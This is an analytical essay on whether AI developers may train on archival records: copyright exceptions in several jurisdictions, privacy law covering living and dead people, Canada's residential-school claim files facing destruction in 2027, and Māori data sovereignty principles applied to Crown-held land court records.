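The library also cautions users to check for third-party intellectual property rights before they reuse anything. That check suits a serial story or an engraving that the newspaper bought from overseas, but it doesn't help a family whose whakapapa a correspondent sent to the paper in 1890, because a family's connection to its whakapapa is not an intellectual property right. A developer could check carefully, find no such rights, and never learn that the family might object.

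People who wrote to Māori-language newspapers chose to publish, and many wanted other Māori to read their news, laments and arguments about land. Their descendants therefore have a weaker objection to AI training than the descendants of Land Court witnesses. The objection still has some force, because someone writing to other Māori in 1890 did not intend the letter for a software company.

### Whether training needs the owner's permission

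For records still in copyright, whether AI developers need the owner's consent depends on the country. Many governments have considered a text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. New Zealand has none. Its closest equivalent is "fair dealing" for research or private study. To decide whether copying is fair, a court would consider its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the person copied, whether they could have bought the work at an ordinary price, and the effect on the work's market. Fair dealing for research or private study also allows only one copy on any one occasion.

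Commercial training fits fair dealing badly. The developer copies whole works, often several times while downloading and cleaning them, and some copyright owners are trying to sell licences for that use. Sims (2026), in *Copyright law review targets AI 'trained' on creative works*, judged the copying that the AI company Anthropic did to train its models extremely unlikely to count as fair dealing in New Zealand. A separate exception covers temporary copies, but only if they have no independent economic significance, and a stored training set is hard to describe that way. A university researcher who trains a small model on one copy of a few departmental reports would have a better argument for fair dealing.

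This protection has a large gap because the Act gives owners exclusive rights over acts "in New Zealand". If a company copies a New Zealand archive's website onto servers in Virginia and trains a model there, whether the copying was lawful will probably depend on American law. The owner might argue that bringing the finished model into New Zealand counts as importing an infringing copy. In Getty Images v Stability AI (2025), the English High Court rejected a similar argument under a similar British statute because the model did not store copies of the photographs.

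American law has no specific exception for AI training, so courts decide case by case whether it is "fair use". In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled that training on lawfully bought and scanned books was fair use. Sims objects that this ruling neglected the market for training licences. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, and it settled that part of the case for US$1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another 2025 case, a different judge ruled for Meta but thought that harm to the market would often defeat a fair use defence. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits in that month alone.

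The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, which must be done in machine-readable form for online material. Owners can't opt out of copying for scientific research by universities and heritage institutions. Japan's exception, in force since 2019, is broader. It allows copying where the aim isn't to enjoy the work's content, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the owner. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI companies want copyright exemptions* attributes Japan's change to the hope of attracting AI business.

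Australia, by contrast, ruled out an exception for text and data mining on 26 October 2025, after the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had asked for views on one in August. The Attorney-General said there were "no plans to weaken copyright protections when it comes to AI", according to Simpsons' *Australian Government rules out text and data mining exception for AI training*. That decision may not be final, since Harfield reports growing opposition in November 2026 to an AI copyright proposal there. MBIE lists both Australia and the United Kingdom among countries that decided against an exception for training. For the United Kingdom, that is correct for commercial developers, but British law has had an exception for non-commercial research since 2014.

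| Place | Does a developer need the owner's permission to train on a work in copyright? (late 2026) |
|---|---|
| New Zealand | Almost certainly, if the copying happens there |
| Australia | Yes |
| European Union | Only if the owner has opted out; for scientific research by universities and heritage institutions, no |
| United Kingdom | Yes for commercial training; no for non-commercial research with lawful access |
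| Japan | Usually not |
| United States | Unsettled; depends on fair use |

Developers do not need a copyright licence for public domain works in any of these places. In Europe, only copyright owners can opt out. The descendants of a Land Court witness cannot, nor can an archive that holds an out-of-copyright minute book, because they have no copyright to reserve. The records with the weakest evidence of consent are often the oldest, which copyright law protects least in most countries.

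### The dispute over the public domain

Many lawyers and librarians see nothing wrong with this. They regard the public domain as a shared resource that nobody can own, and the growth of copyright as the threat to it. In *The Romance of the Public Domain* (2004), the law professors Anupam Chander and Madhavi Sunder agreed that copyright had grown too far, but thought its critics trusted the public domain too much. The "romance" is the belief that a resource legally open to everyone will benefit everyone equally, when those with money, knowledge and equipment benefit far more. Their examples included plants and traditional medicine, which companies in rich countries took freely from poorer ones and used to develop products they could patent.

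AI training fits their argument closely. An iwi and a large AI company have the same legal right to download the Papers Past files, but only the company can afford to train a large general-purpose model on them along with trillions of other words. Yet open files also help people with little money. An iwi could use them to build a modest tool for its own language, and a historian can search them for free.

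Chander and Sunder's complaint is mainly about who gains, so money or shared benefits might partly answer it. Money does not answer the complaint that the anthropologist Kimberly Christen made in *Does Information Really Want to Be Free?* (2012). The title refers to a slogan of the early computer age. Christen objected that the slogan leaves out how Indigenous material became available. Collectors, missionaries and officials took much of it when people could hardly refuse. Christen had worked with Warumungu people in central Australia on a digital archive where what someone can see depends on matters such as family and gender. The Warumungu were sharing their knowledge under their own rules about who should have it.

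On this view, the expiry of a collector's copyright cannot settle whether a song is free to use, because the collector never had the authority to release it. That seems right, and it shows that the public domain is poor evidence of consent, but it does not establish who could give consent now.

In *Who Owns Native Culture?* (2003), the anthropologist Michael F. Brown accepted that Indigenous people had suffered real wrongs but doubted that rights resembling copyright would repair them. Cultures borrow from one another, members of a community disagree about what is secret, and someone would have to decide who speaks for the group. A permanent right over culture could also restrict later artists, historians and dissenters within the community. Brown preferred that institutions and communities negotiate case by case.

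Two of these objections apply well to archives. A police file from the 1860s might concern several hapū that fought on different sides, and one might want it widely known while another wants it closed. It would also be dangerous to give any group a veto over history, just as it would be to give a government one. The worry about later artists applies less well, because a rule against training a commercial model on a minute book doesn't stop anyone reading it, quoting it or writing a song about it. Brown was arguing against control over culture in general, and a limit on one industrial use is much narrower. His preferred remedy, negotiation, also depends on the company agreeing to negotiate, which it has little reason to do if the files are free and already online.

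Open-access advocates also fear that if archives may restrict old works for good reasons, others will do so for bad ones. For years, some museums claimed new copyright in photographs of paintings that had long been free to copy, and charged for the photographs. Europeana, the EU-funded website for European heritage, responded in 2010 with a charter that opposed creating new rights in public-domain works through digitisation. Advocates also point to the benefits of openness. Kelly (2026), in *Copyright terms and the public domain guide*, written for DigitalNZ, calls the works that enter the public domain each 1 January a "fresh wave of resources" for creativity.

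This is a strong argument against creating new property rights in old works, but a weaker one against taking care over how they are supplied. Public-domain status means nobody can sue for copyright infringement over a copy. It doesn't oblige a library to prepare the text of a century of newspapers as a convenient download. The National Library could leave a newspaper out of its bulk files, or consult the descendants of the paper's writers before including it, without claiming any right in it. People could still read the newspaper online and crawlers could still copy it, so leaving it out would only slow a company down. The same choice would matter far more for material that isn't yet online.

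Since 2000, governments have debated how to protect traditional knowledge and "traditional cultural expressions", such as songs, stories and designs, in a committee of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for copyright and patents. Indigenous representatives there have argued that much of their heritage is in the public domain only because outsiders published it. The United States and others want freely available material to stay free. One approach in the draft text would give strong control over secret and sacred material, and perhaps require only credit and respectful use for what is already widely known. Drafts have also included exceptions for archives, libraries and museums.

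In 2024 WIPO's members adopted a treaty that requires patent applicants to disclose the source of genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. It doesn't cover songs or stories. Even the tiered approach, which bases protection on how widely known the material is, might do little about training on old newspapers, since any company could call their contents widely known. It could do more for a minute book that only a few researchers had opened, provided negotiators considered how widely known a record was before an archive scanned it.

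A similar argument remains unresolved in New Zealand. The Waitangi Tribunal, which inquires into Crown breaches of te Tiriti, recommended new protections for Māori works in 2011. The 2026 MBIE paper puts off both generative AI and Māori cultural intellectual property, citing insufficient consensus or certainty about either. A lawyer quoted in de Leon's *New Zealand announces amendments to copyright law* found it disappointing that the law changes swiftly after international agreements but does not protect Indigenous knowledge. Cabinet has told the minister to report back on generative AI by 31 March 2027 but set no date for the work on Māori cultural intellectual property.

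## Privacy law, confidential records and the dead

Copyright usually belongs to whoever wrote or commissioned a record. Privacy law protects the person the record describes, but it mostly doesn't give that person a right to refuse its use. Privacy laws limit what an organisation may do with personal information according to why it obtained the information, with some exceptions. Consent is one exception, and an organisation that qualifies for another doesn't need consent.

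Privacy law does not always require consent, and there are good reasons for this. A tax office could not work if taxpayers could refuse to appear in its files, and nobody could write a critical history of a living politician who refused consent. But the same rules often let a developer lawfully train a model on records about living people without asking them.

### New Zealand's Privacy Act

The information privacy principles in the New Zealand Parliament's *Privacy Act 2020* (2020) bind government agencies, companies and most other organisations. They also bind an overseas company that carries on business in New Zealand, even if it has no office there and holds the information elsewhere. A developer can probably avoid the Copyright Act by copying and training in Virginia, but this would not exempt a developer doing business in New Zealand from the Privacy Act, at least on paper.

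The Act protects information about an identifiable individual, and it defines an individual as a natural person "other than a deceased natural person". For the living, principle 10 is the main limit on reuse. An organisation that obtained information for one purpose may not use it for another unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the person's authorisation, a directly related purpose, use in a form that doesn't identify the person, and research that won't be published in an identifying form.

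Suppose a crawler copies a 1987 newspaper report of a court case from a library's website, and the woman it names is now 70. Principle 2 would normally require the developer to collect information from her directly, but it exempts publicly available information. Principle 10, which restricts using information for a new purpose, hardly applies because the developer collected the page to train on it. The developer still has to show that it needs the information for a lawful purpose and collected it by fair means. It must also take reasonable steps to check that the information is accurate, up to date and not misleading before using it. No developer checks billions of pages by hand for old convictions, and a regulator might well accept automatic filtering as reasonable.

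The library is slightly more restricted than the crawler. If it holds newspapers for preservation and then supplies them for training, it may have to rely on the exception for publicly available sources, which applies only where the new use or disclosure "would not be unfair or unreasonable". The library could argue that giving the public access was always one of its purposes.

The Act is less clear about an open file that exists only in a box in Wellington. Anyone may ask to see it, but the exception covers a "publication" generally available to the public, which suggests more than one copy on a shelf. If the file doesn't qualify, putting a scan online changes its status under privacy law, and the people it describes have no say in that decision. Section 24 protects disclosures that another law authorises or requires, so letting readers inspect open records is safe. It is harder to say whether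 the section covers giving a company a bulk copy, unless the Chief Archivist has authorised the copying.

A contractor that scans files for an archive doesn't normally count as holding the information, but if it uses the files for its own purposes, such as training its own model, it becomes a holder too and must comply with the principles. An archive that discloses unpublished information to a foreign company for research must have grounds to believe that comparable privacy safeguards will apply, unless the archive relies on the exception for published sources.

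### Notice, complaints and the Commissioner's guidance

Since 1 May 2026, principle 3A has required organisations that collect personal information from someone other than the person concerned to take reasonable steps to tell that person why they collected it and who will receive it. The principle does not require the person's consent, but notice would at least give them a chance to complain.

Most archival training falls under exceptions to the duty to notify. Organisations don't have to notify anyone if the information is publicly available, if notice isn't reasonably practicable, or if they will use the information for research without publishing it in an identifying form. A narrow exception for archiving also covers an agency that collects information to decide whether it has enduring value for the public, where giving notice would seriously impair that work. It wouldn't cover a developer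 training on the same records.

Principle 3A doesn't apply to information collected before it came into force. It probably does apply to a developer that obtains a 1985 file in 2027, because the developer itself collects the information that year. The developer would have to tell the people in the file about the collection if the file is unpublished and they are easy to find, which is likely to be rare.

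People can ask an organisation to correct information about them, and the Act's definition of correction includes deletion. The organisation may refuse, but it must then take reasonable steps to attach the person's own statement to the record so that anyone who reads the record also sees the statement. A developer cannot attach a statement to a model's weights the way an archivist can attach one to a paper file.

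Someone who thinks an organisation has breached the principles can complain to the Privacy Commissioner, and the case may go on to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, but they generally can't sue. Courts will directly enforce only a person's right to see information that a public agency holds about them.

In 2023 guidance on AI, the Commissioner told organisations to assess the privacy risks before they use an AI tool, to be open about using it, to talk to Māori about the effects on their information, and to ask whether the tool's training data is "relevant, reliable, and ethical". That last question goes beyond what the Act strictly requires of a crawler, and the guidance doesn't change the law. That year the Commissioner also joined regulators from Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere in reminding companies that privacy law still applies to personal information on public websites.

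The Act comes closest to giving individuals a veto in a little-known procedure that lets an organisation ask the Commissioner to authorise a use that would otherwise breach the principles. The Commissioner must weigh the public interest against harm to the people concerned, and may not authorise the use of a person's information if that person objects. An objection has much less force when the organisation relies on an exception instead.

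### The European rules

Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 treats archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible with the data's original purpose. A welfare office can therefore pass its old files to a national archive without asking the people in them for permission.

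Article 89 of the GDPR requires archives to have safeguards, use no more personal data than they need, and replace names with codes where that would still serve the purpose. National law may then limit people's rights to see, correct or object to the use of their data, if those rights would seriously impair the archive's work. The GDPR's preamble links public-interest archiving to bodies with a legal duty to acquire, preserve and give access to records. That description fits a national archive but not a company with a copy of the archive's website. The company may still argue that training is scientific research, which under the preamble is a broad category that includes privately funded work.

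Commercial developers more often rely on "legitimate interests". They must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, how this applies to AI. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) confirmed that developers can use this ground and left regulators to judge each case. The test includes what people could reasonably expect, and whether they knew their data was online. A man whose childhood welfare file appeared on a website 50 years later has a strong argument that he couldn't have expected its use in AI training. State archives can't rely on legitimate interests for their public tasks and need a basis in legislation instead.

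The Board also refused to assume that a trained model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, whether by attacking it or by asking it ordinary questions. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* describes this as a case-by-case analysis. If the model fails the test, the GDPR continues to apply to it. Where a developer trained unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase the dataset or even the model. But if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers its use, so someone who proves that the training was unlawful may still be unable to stop the model from being used.

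A&O Shearman notes in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* that the opinion doesn't cover compatibility of purposes or special category data, which includes health, religion and ethnic origin. Archives particularly need guidance on both, and police, hospital and welfare files are full of special category data. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues reported in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that organisations welcomed the confirmation but had hoped for more practical answers.

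In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state explicitly that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for processing personal data for AI, and to give people an unconditional right to object. Few people whose records are in an archive would know that a developer has their data, so few could use that right.

### One case file

Suppose a New Zealand welfare officer opened a file in 1974 on a nine-year-old boy in foster care. The file mentions his foster mother's treatment in a psychiatric hospital. The officer died in 1990 and the foster mother in 2018, but her grandchildren are alive. The boy is now 61 and is claiming compensation for abuse in the foster home. The ministry wants to train a model on files like this one to help its staff answer claims.

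The claimant has the most protection. The ministry obtained the information to look after him as a child, and training a model is probably not directly related to that purpose. The ministry might remove his name and rely on the exception for information that doesn't identify anyone, but a detailed account of one childhood can identify someone without a name. He can demand to see the file and ask for corrections, but he can't forbid the training outright unless the ministry has to ask the Commissioner for authorisation.

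The Privacy Act protects neither the officer nor the foster mother. The Act lets the Commissioner extend the principles to the dead through a code of practice for a particular sector. The health code does this by limiting what health agencies may disclose about a patient for 20 years after death. That code would cover the hospital's own notes on the foster mother, but not the welfare officer's summary of them in a ministry file.

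The GDPR doesn't apply to the dead, although member states may make their own rules. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death. Canada's federal Privacy Act protects personal information from disclosure for 20 years after death, as the Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine* (2017).

| Person in the file | New Zealand's Privacy Act | GDPR | Canada's federal Privacy Act |
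|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant, living | Protected, usually without a veto | Protected; health details need a stronger legal ground | Protected, but officials may disclose for research |
| Official, died 1990 | Not protected | Not protected | Protection ended in 2010 |
| Foster mother, died 2018 | Not protected in the ministry's file | Not protected in most countries; until 2028 in Denmark | Protected until 2038 |

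The grandchildren can sometimes rely on their own privacy rights. In 2007 European regulators gave the example of a dead woman with haemophilia. Her illness reveals that her son has the disease too, so information about it is also information about him. The foster mother's grandchildren might make the same argument if she had an inheritable illness, but probably not if the file records only that she was cruel or unhappy.

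In New Zealand, the foster mother's protection comes from the access restriction on child welfare files. It will probably keep hers closed to the public until the 2070s, but it doesn't prevent the ministry from using its own files.

### The residential-school testimony

Canada has had to decide what happens to tens of thousands of files about the abuse of Indigenous children at residential schools. From the 1860s to the 1990s, the state required more than 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children to attend these schools, which churches ran and the government funded. Thousands suffered physical, psychological and sexual abuse. Survivors sued, and in 2006 they reached a settlement with the government and the churches.

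The settlement created the Independent Assessment Process, in which survivors of serious abuse could claim compensation. Claimants wrote a first-person account and, in cases that didn't settle, answered an adjudicator's questions at a private hearing. Everyone at a hearing signed a confidentiality agreement. A points system set the payment according to the acts and harm that claimants proved. Some claimants also had to produce medical, tax, school or prison records. One lawyer described a finished file as "a very dark and very partial biography". By June 2014 there were 37,716 claims, and the government held copies of the files.

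The settlement also set up a Truth and Reconciliation Commission to create a public history of the schools, and the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation (NCTR) to keep its archive. The commission argued that the claim files were government records, which the Library and Archives of Canada Act forbids anyone to destroy without the national archivist's written consent. The government and the NCTR broadly agreed. The Chief Adjudicator, who ran the claims process, argued that the files were court records and that the parties had meant them to be destroyed. The Assembly of First Nations (AFN), which represents First Nations chiefs, and several Catholic bodies that had been defendants also supported destroying them.

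In 2014 an Ontario judge, Paul Perell, ordered the files destroyed after 15 years, except those that claimants chose to keep. A majority of the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2016, finding that the files weren't government records because the adjudicators were independent and the department held its copies only as a party to the claims. Justice Sharpe disagreed because a government department physically had the files and, in his view, no adjudicator could promise claimants that the laws of Canada wouldn't apply to them. The court also rejected the Catholic bodies' argument that a file could go to the archive only with their consent as well as the claimant's.

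The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in October 2017 without deciding whether the files were government records. It held that the judges supervising the settlement could decide what happened to the files either way. It then interpreted the settlement as a contract and found that claimants and alleged abusers had both relied on a promise of confidentiality, and that the process could not have worked without it.

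Much of the court's reasoning concerns the weakness of ordinary privacy and archives law. Besides the 20-year limit, Canada's Privacy Act allows disclosure for research and might have let alleged abusers ask for what their accusers had said. About 32 per cent of claims included allegations against other students, who often came from the same community as the claimant. Phil Fontaine, the AFN's national chief during the negotiations and a party to the case, warned that sealing the files for a century would only postpone the harm to the descendants of both the accusers and the accused. The court refused to let the state "conscript" survivors' stories for public education.

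However, a government guide for claimants said that the national archive kept such information for 30 years and that only the national archivist could destroy government records. The court gave this no weight, because the guide was subordinate to the settlement and the passage had apparently been copied from an older scheme. A claimant who had read the guide might still have expected the file to survive. The court also admitted that its order might defeat the wishes of claimants who had died before being offered a choice, but thought destroying their records "a lesser injustice" than disclosing records that most people had expected to stay private.

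*In Defence of Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine*, a comment in the Saskatchewan Law Review, defends the ruling as respecting individual autonomy. That argument is persuasive for survivors who knew they had a choice, but few seem to have known.

### The 2027 deadline

The records are due to be destroyed on 19 September 2027, exactly 15 years after the deadline for claims. Until then, claimants can choose to keep their own records privately or have the NCTR preserve them. McLeod (2026) reports in *‘Almost too much to contemplate’* that a private company will carry out the destruction.

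By late November 2026, 109 of more than 38,000 survivors, or about 0.3 per cent, had preserved their records (Walker, 2026, *Feds launch new IAP notice program*). Experts had recommended community meetings to explain the choice, but in 2018 Perell approved a programme without the meetings because of concerns about confidentiality. It consisted of a media campaign of about four months in 2019, a website, and information packages for 1,200 Indigenous communities. Officials wrote directly to only 34 survivors, all living outside Canada. A survivor Connie Walker interviewed for *Only 34 Survivors received letters about Residential School record destruction* (2026) knew about the deadline but wasn't sure how the process worked.

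The other 99.7 per cent do not necessarily want their files destroyed. Some surely do, and have no need to act. Others may never have heard of the choice, or may find the subject too painful to reopen. Under the court's rule, silence means refusal, which seems right for testimony that people gave under a promise of secrecy. But if officials advertise the choice badly, they will destroy records that some people wanted to keep. An archive that used radio advertisements to ask thousands of people to agree to AI training would probably get a similarly tiny response, and would learn just as little about what the rest thought.

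The federal government announced a second notice programme in November 2026, with radio and online advertising and more packages for communities, but again no direct contact. The NCTR had no part in developing it. *Resolution calls for AFN to reverse position in IAP court case* (Walker, 2026) describes a draft resolution for the AFN to withdraw its support for destruction and press for a suspension or extension of the deadline. The resolution needs 60 per cent of the vote at an assembly from 6 to 10 December 2026. The order will stand unless a court or Parliament intervenes.

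The case is a limited guide to AI training. The court thought its interpretation of the settlement would have little value as a precedent, and the ruling depends on a promise of secrecy that most records don't carry. Clerks of the Māori Land Court, for example, made no such promise to witnesses. Still, the court took seriously an idea mostly absent from privacy statutes, that people who tell their story for one purpose should control whether anyone uses it for another.

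### Groups and the dead

Individual control leaves out people with a stake in someone else's story. The draft AFN resolution also asks for independent reviewers to search the testimony for information about children who died or disappeared at the schools. A survivor's account might say where another child is buried, but that child's family has no right to it under the court's order, and the survivor may have died without choosing what happens to it. Walker, whose late father was sexually abused by a priest at a residential school, asks in the title of another article, *Who is protected by the destruction of Indian Residential School records?* (2026).

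Privacy law doesn't protect communities as such. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner must take account of "cultural perspectives on privacy", but the privacy principles protect only identifiable individuals. Removing names, the usual way to comply, therefore doesn't protect a group. A developer could strip every name from interviews with members of one hapū and still train on the hapū's account of its own history. One claimant in the Canadian case warned that her community was so small that people could identify her even without her name. Māori claims to authority over data about Māori rest on foundations outside the Privacy Act.

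The dead could have more protection without a new Act. The Commissioner can issue codes for particular sectors, and one for archives could cover people for, say, 20 years after death and set conditions on AI training. A body representing archivists could apply for such a code. An iwi probably couldn't, because only bodies that represent a class of agency, industry, profession or calling may apply, though the Commissioner can also issue a code without an application. Historians would have reason to worry about a broad code, because it could also protect dead officials who ran abusive institutions. A 20-year code would also do nothing for the witnesses in the Land Court minute books, who have been dead for a century or more, whatever moral claim they may still have.

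## Māori data sovereignty and records held by the Crown

Māori data sovereignty is the claim that iwi, hapū and whānau should be able to stop a company training a model on their history. The Privacy Act does not give an iwi this power, because it protects individuals. "Māori data" means digital or digitisable information or knowledge about or from Māori people, their language, culture, resources or environments, so it includes a paper minute book that could be scanned.

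### Te Tiriti and the network

The claim to Māori data sovereignty rests mainly on te Tiriti. In the Māori text, which most of the chiefs signed, the chiefs gave the Crown kāwanatanga (government), and the Crown guaranteed the chiefs, the hapū and all the people tino rangatiratanga (full authority) over their lands, villages and taonga. The English text promises only undisturbed possession of lands, forests, fisheries and other property. Whether te Tiriti covers records therefore depends largely on whether data is a taonga. Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues argue in *Māori Data Governance Model* (2023) that it is, because data carries ancestral knowledge that Māori need to pass on. This argument is easier to accept for a genealogy recited in court than for a list of vehicle registrations.

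Supporters also rely on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Māori researchers attended a workshop in Australia in July 2015 on what the Declaration meant for data. That October, participants at a meeting in Hopuhopu, Waikato, agreed to form Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, and members approved its charter in April 2016. According to Te Mana Raraunga's *Our Data, Our Sovereignty, Our Future*, the founders wanted to protect Māori interests as governments and researchers opened up more data.

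The network uses "data sovereignty" to mean that Māori data should be subject to Māori governance wherever it is stored. Governments usually use the term to mean that data is subject to the laws of the country where it is stored. A developer who copies an archive's website to Virginia may avoid New Zealand's Copyright Act. On the network's view, the developer still needs permission from the same people, though a court in Virginia would have no obvious reason to agree.

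### Six principles and one request

Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (October 2018) contains six principles. To see what they would require of an archive, suppose a company asks Archives New Zealand for scans of one district's Land Court minute books to train a model to read nineteenth-century handwriting. The books are out of copyright and open to readers.

Rangatiratanga (authority) gives Māori control over data at every stage, from creation to reuse, so the archive would have to take the company's request to Māori before answering, even though anyone can already read the books. Māori data should also stay in New Zealand whenever possible, so the archive might let the company train on a server in Wellington instead of sending it the scans. Māori also have a right to data that helps them govern themselves. If the archive scanned the books for the company and gave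 the tribes nothing, it would breach this principle even if the tribes had approved the request.

Whakapapa (relationships) extends genealogy to data. The archive should be able to tell users where a record came from, why and in what setting it was collected, and who was involved. A company that reduced the minute books to plain text would lose the information that the witnesses were claiming land and that most clerks relied on interpreters. Whakapapa also calls for categories that suit Māori needs, which might mean sorting by hapū, and for protection against future harm. Even a handwriting model could lead to harm, because the company could use it to extract every genealogy in the books.

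Under the principle of whanaungatanga (obligations), anyone who manages or releases Māori data is accountable to the people it came from. This would include both the archive and the company training the model. Individuals' rights must also be balanced with those of their group, and in some contexts "collective Māori rights will prevail over those of individuals."

Even if a witness's great-granddaughter is happy for the company to use the testimony, she can't agree for the hundreds of living people who may share the lines of descent the witness recited. Kukutai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to genetic data, which is both personal and collective.

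The clause letting the group's rights prevail in some contexts could also harm individuals. A woman may want a researcher to use her account of violence in her family when her elders want it kept private. A hapū might approve training a model on a recording even though the speaker's son objects. The brief doesn't list those contexts or explain who would decide. The case for collective priority is stronger for shared information, such as a genealogy, than for one person's experience.

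Kotahitanga (collective benefit) concerns what Māori gain. The archive could require the company to give the transcripts and the finished model to the hapū concerned and to train Māori staff to run the model. Handwriting recognition suits this arrangement because many descendants would probably like a searchable transcript. The archive would still need to ask permission, however generous the offer, because consent is a separate requirement.

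Free, prior and informed consent "shall underpin the collection and use of all data from or about Māori". This means that a people agrees through its own institutions, without pressure, in advance and with full information. The requirement comes under manaakitanga (reciprocity), which also covers protecting people's dignity and avoiding analysis that blames or stigmatises Māori. No witness in the 1870s agreed to AI training, so on a strict reading the archive would have to get consent from their descendants or refuse the company.

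The next sentence is more flexible: "Less defined types of consent shall be balanced by stronger governance arrangements." It would suit a 1985 interview whose speaker signed a form allowing "research". The archive could accept that vague consent and compensate with controls such as a Māori panel with power to refuse, a ban on extracting genealogies, and inspections of the company's work.

Governance probably cannot replace consent that nobody gave. A "less defined" consent is still consent, so the wording favours asking the descendants. An archive may prefer to rely on governance because it could then appoint a panel without approaching a hapū.

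Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) requires the archive to store and transfer data in ways that let Māori look after it, with tikanga guiding access and use. Under its last clause, Māori decide which Māori data is tapu (controlled access) and which is noa (open). New Zealand law gives that decision to the head of a government agency, so this clause conflicts with the Public Records Act more directly than any other.

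The two systems also restrict different things. Access restrictions under the Act usually end on a set date, but tapu need not. Tapu restricts who may use knowledge, and how, without necessarily making it secret. Many Māori regard whakapapa (genealogy) as tapu, yet speakers recite it in front of large gatherings. An archive's catalogue marks a record as either open or restricted, so it cannot show that people may read a genealogy but not train an AI model on it.

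### Reuse, sharing and return

The principles came from a network of advocates, but the *Māori Data Governance Model* was written for the public service. Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of the iwi leaders' group on data, published it in 2023. Work began under an agreement between the iwi leaders and Stats NZ, the national statistics agency. In 2020 iwi leaders and other Māori representatives met senior staff from 16 agencies to decide what the Model should do. Māori members of a joint working group then designed it, while officials studied how to put it into practice.

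Kukutai and colleagues want agencies to get active consent before they use or share Māori data for a new purpose. They reject "social licence", the assumption that the public would accept a use if asked. They criticise the government's main research database because it links people's education, benefit, health and justice records without their active consent.

Some work on Māori data sovereignty treats consent as a continuing negotiation. People may agree to one use and refuse another, and a child may grow up and want to revoke consent that a parent gave. When someone dies, the whānau and the agency would have to settle whether the consent still applies. Datasets should carry flags showing what people agreed to, and officials should keep those flags when they combine datasets. This arrangement fails when a model is trained on the data, because the model's weights do not keep the flags.

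The Model's minimum requirements are much weaker than its aims. Māori should have a right to know whether someone is using their data to develop or train a system, to be free from deceptive, coercive or harmful practices, and to question and influence systems that affect them. The requirements do not include a right to refuse. The Model recommends that agencies aim for free, prior and informed consent and, "at minimum", not share data that people provided on the explicit understanding that it would not be shared. Land Court witnesses received no such assurance, so an agency could meet the minimum by telling an iwi that it was training on the minute books.

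Consent to collection also gives people little control over the questions their data is later used to answer. The 1991 census recorded iwi affiliation nationally for the first time in nearly a century, which was useful to iwi leaders. In 1996 a researcher named Gould used people's answers to rank the 16 largest iwi by social and economic measures, and attributed the differences partly to how far each iwi had accepted European ways.

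Kukutai and colleagues want Māori to decide when and with whom agencies share Māori data, through negotiated agreements that also cover requests from outside companies. They want agencies to publish a dataset containing Māori data as open data only if the relevant Māori group or authority permits it. This would apply to much more than confidential files. For example, the National Library would need permission to add a Māori-language newspaper to its free bulk files, even if the copyright had expired.

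Return can be partial or full. Ngāti Tiipa, a Waikato group, acquired digital copies of colonial land data from the Māori Land Court, Archives New Zealand and other official sources. Under full return, the agency would hand over the data and delete its own copies, unless Māori agreed that it could keep some. An agency that needed the data again would ask for temporary access. A company would have to negotiate with the iwi, which could refuse access to material that nobody had put online.

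Full return is hard to reconcile with the Public Records Act, under which an agency generally can't dispose of public records without the Chief Archivist's authority. An approved iwi repository, which Kukutai and colleagues mention, wouldn't solve this, because the Chief Archivist keeps control of the records. Deleting the Crown's copies could also hurt other Māori, because land files are evidence of how the Crown acquired land, and several hapū may need the same file to prove their claims. Many iwi and hapū also can't afford to hold and use their own data. The Model proposes public funding and, where necessary, an independent body to look after the data for them.

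### The 2025 AI framework

Te Kāhui Raraunga added a framework for AI on 30 October 2025. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) lists its safeguards as regular checks for bias, clear accountability, openness about algorithms, and the ability to change or leave a system that proves to be prejudiced. The framework also proposes a single government-wide AI policy, a public register of the algorithms that agencies use, and an independent monitor.

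Te Kāhui Raraunga also wants to overhaul the Algorithm Charter, a set of commitments that 27 agencies had signed by 2023. A review of the charter's first year found that many of those agencies were unsure how to apply its principles.

Most of these measures deal with systems that agencies use. An agency that stops using a biased system protects the people it serves, but it can't withdraw records a supplier has already used for training. Comments by Kirikowhai Mikaere, Te Kāhui Raraunga's lead technician, would be more useful to an archive asked to supply training data. Mikaere told RNZ that people had provided data without really permitting its use in AI and should ask for free, prior consent.

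Principles of Māori algorithmic sovereignty from the University of Waikato go further and require the consent of any Māori community that an algorithm "is applied to", for both its development and its use. This protects the people the algorithm is used on, who may not be the people in its training data. If an agency used a model trained on one tribe's minute books to process another tribe's land applications, the second tribe could refuse under this clause, but the first would have to rely on its control over its data.

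### The Waitangi Tribunal on archives and digital trade

The strongest official support for Māori authority over Crown-held knowledge comes from the Waitangi Tribunal. In 1991 claimants from several iwi lodged Wai 262, a claim about law and policy affecting Māori culture and identity. The Tribunal's report on the claim, *Ko Aotearoa Tēnei* (2011), has a chapter called "When the Crown Controls Mātauranga Māori", part of which covers archives and libraries.

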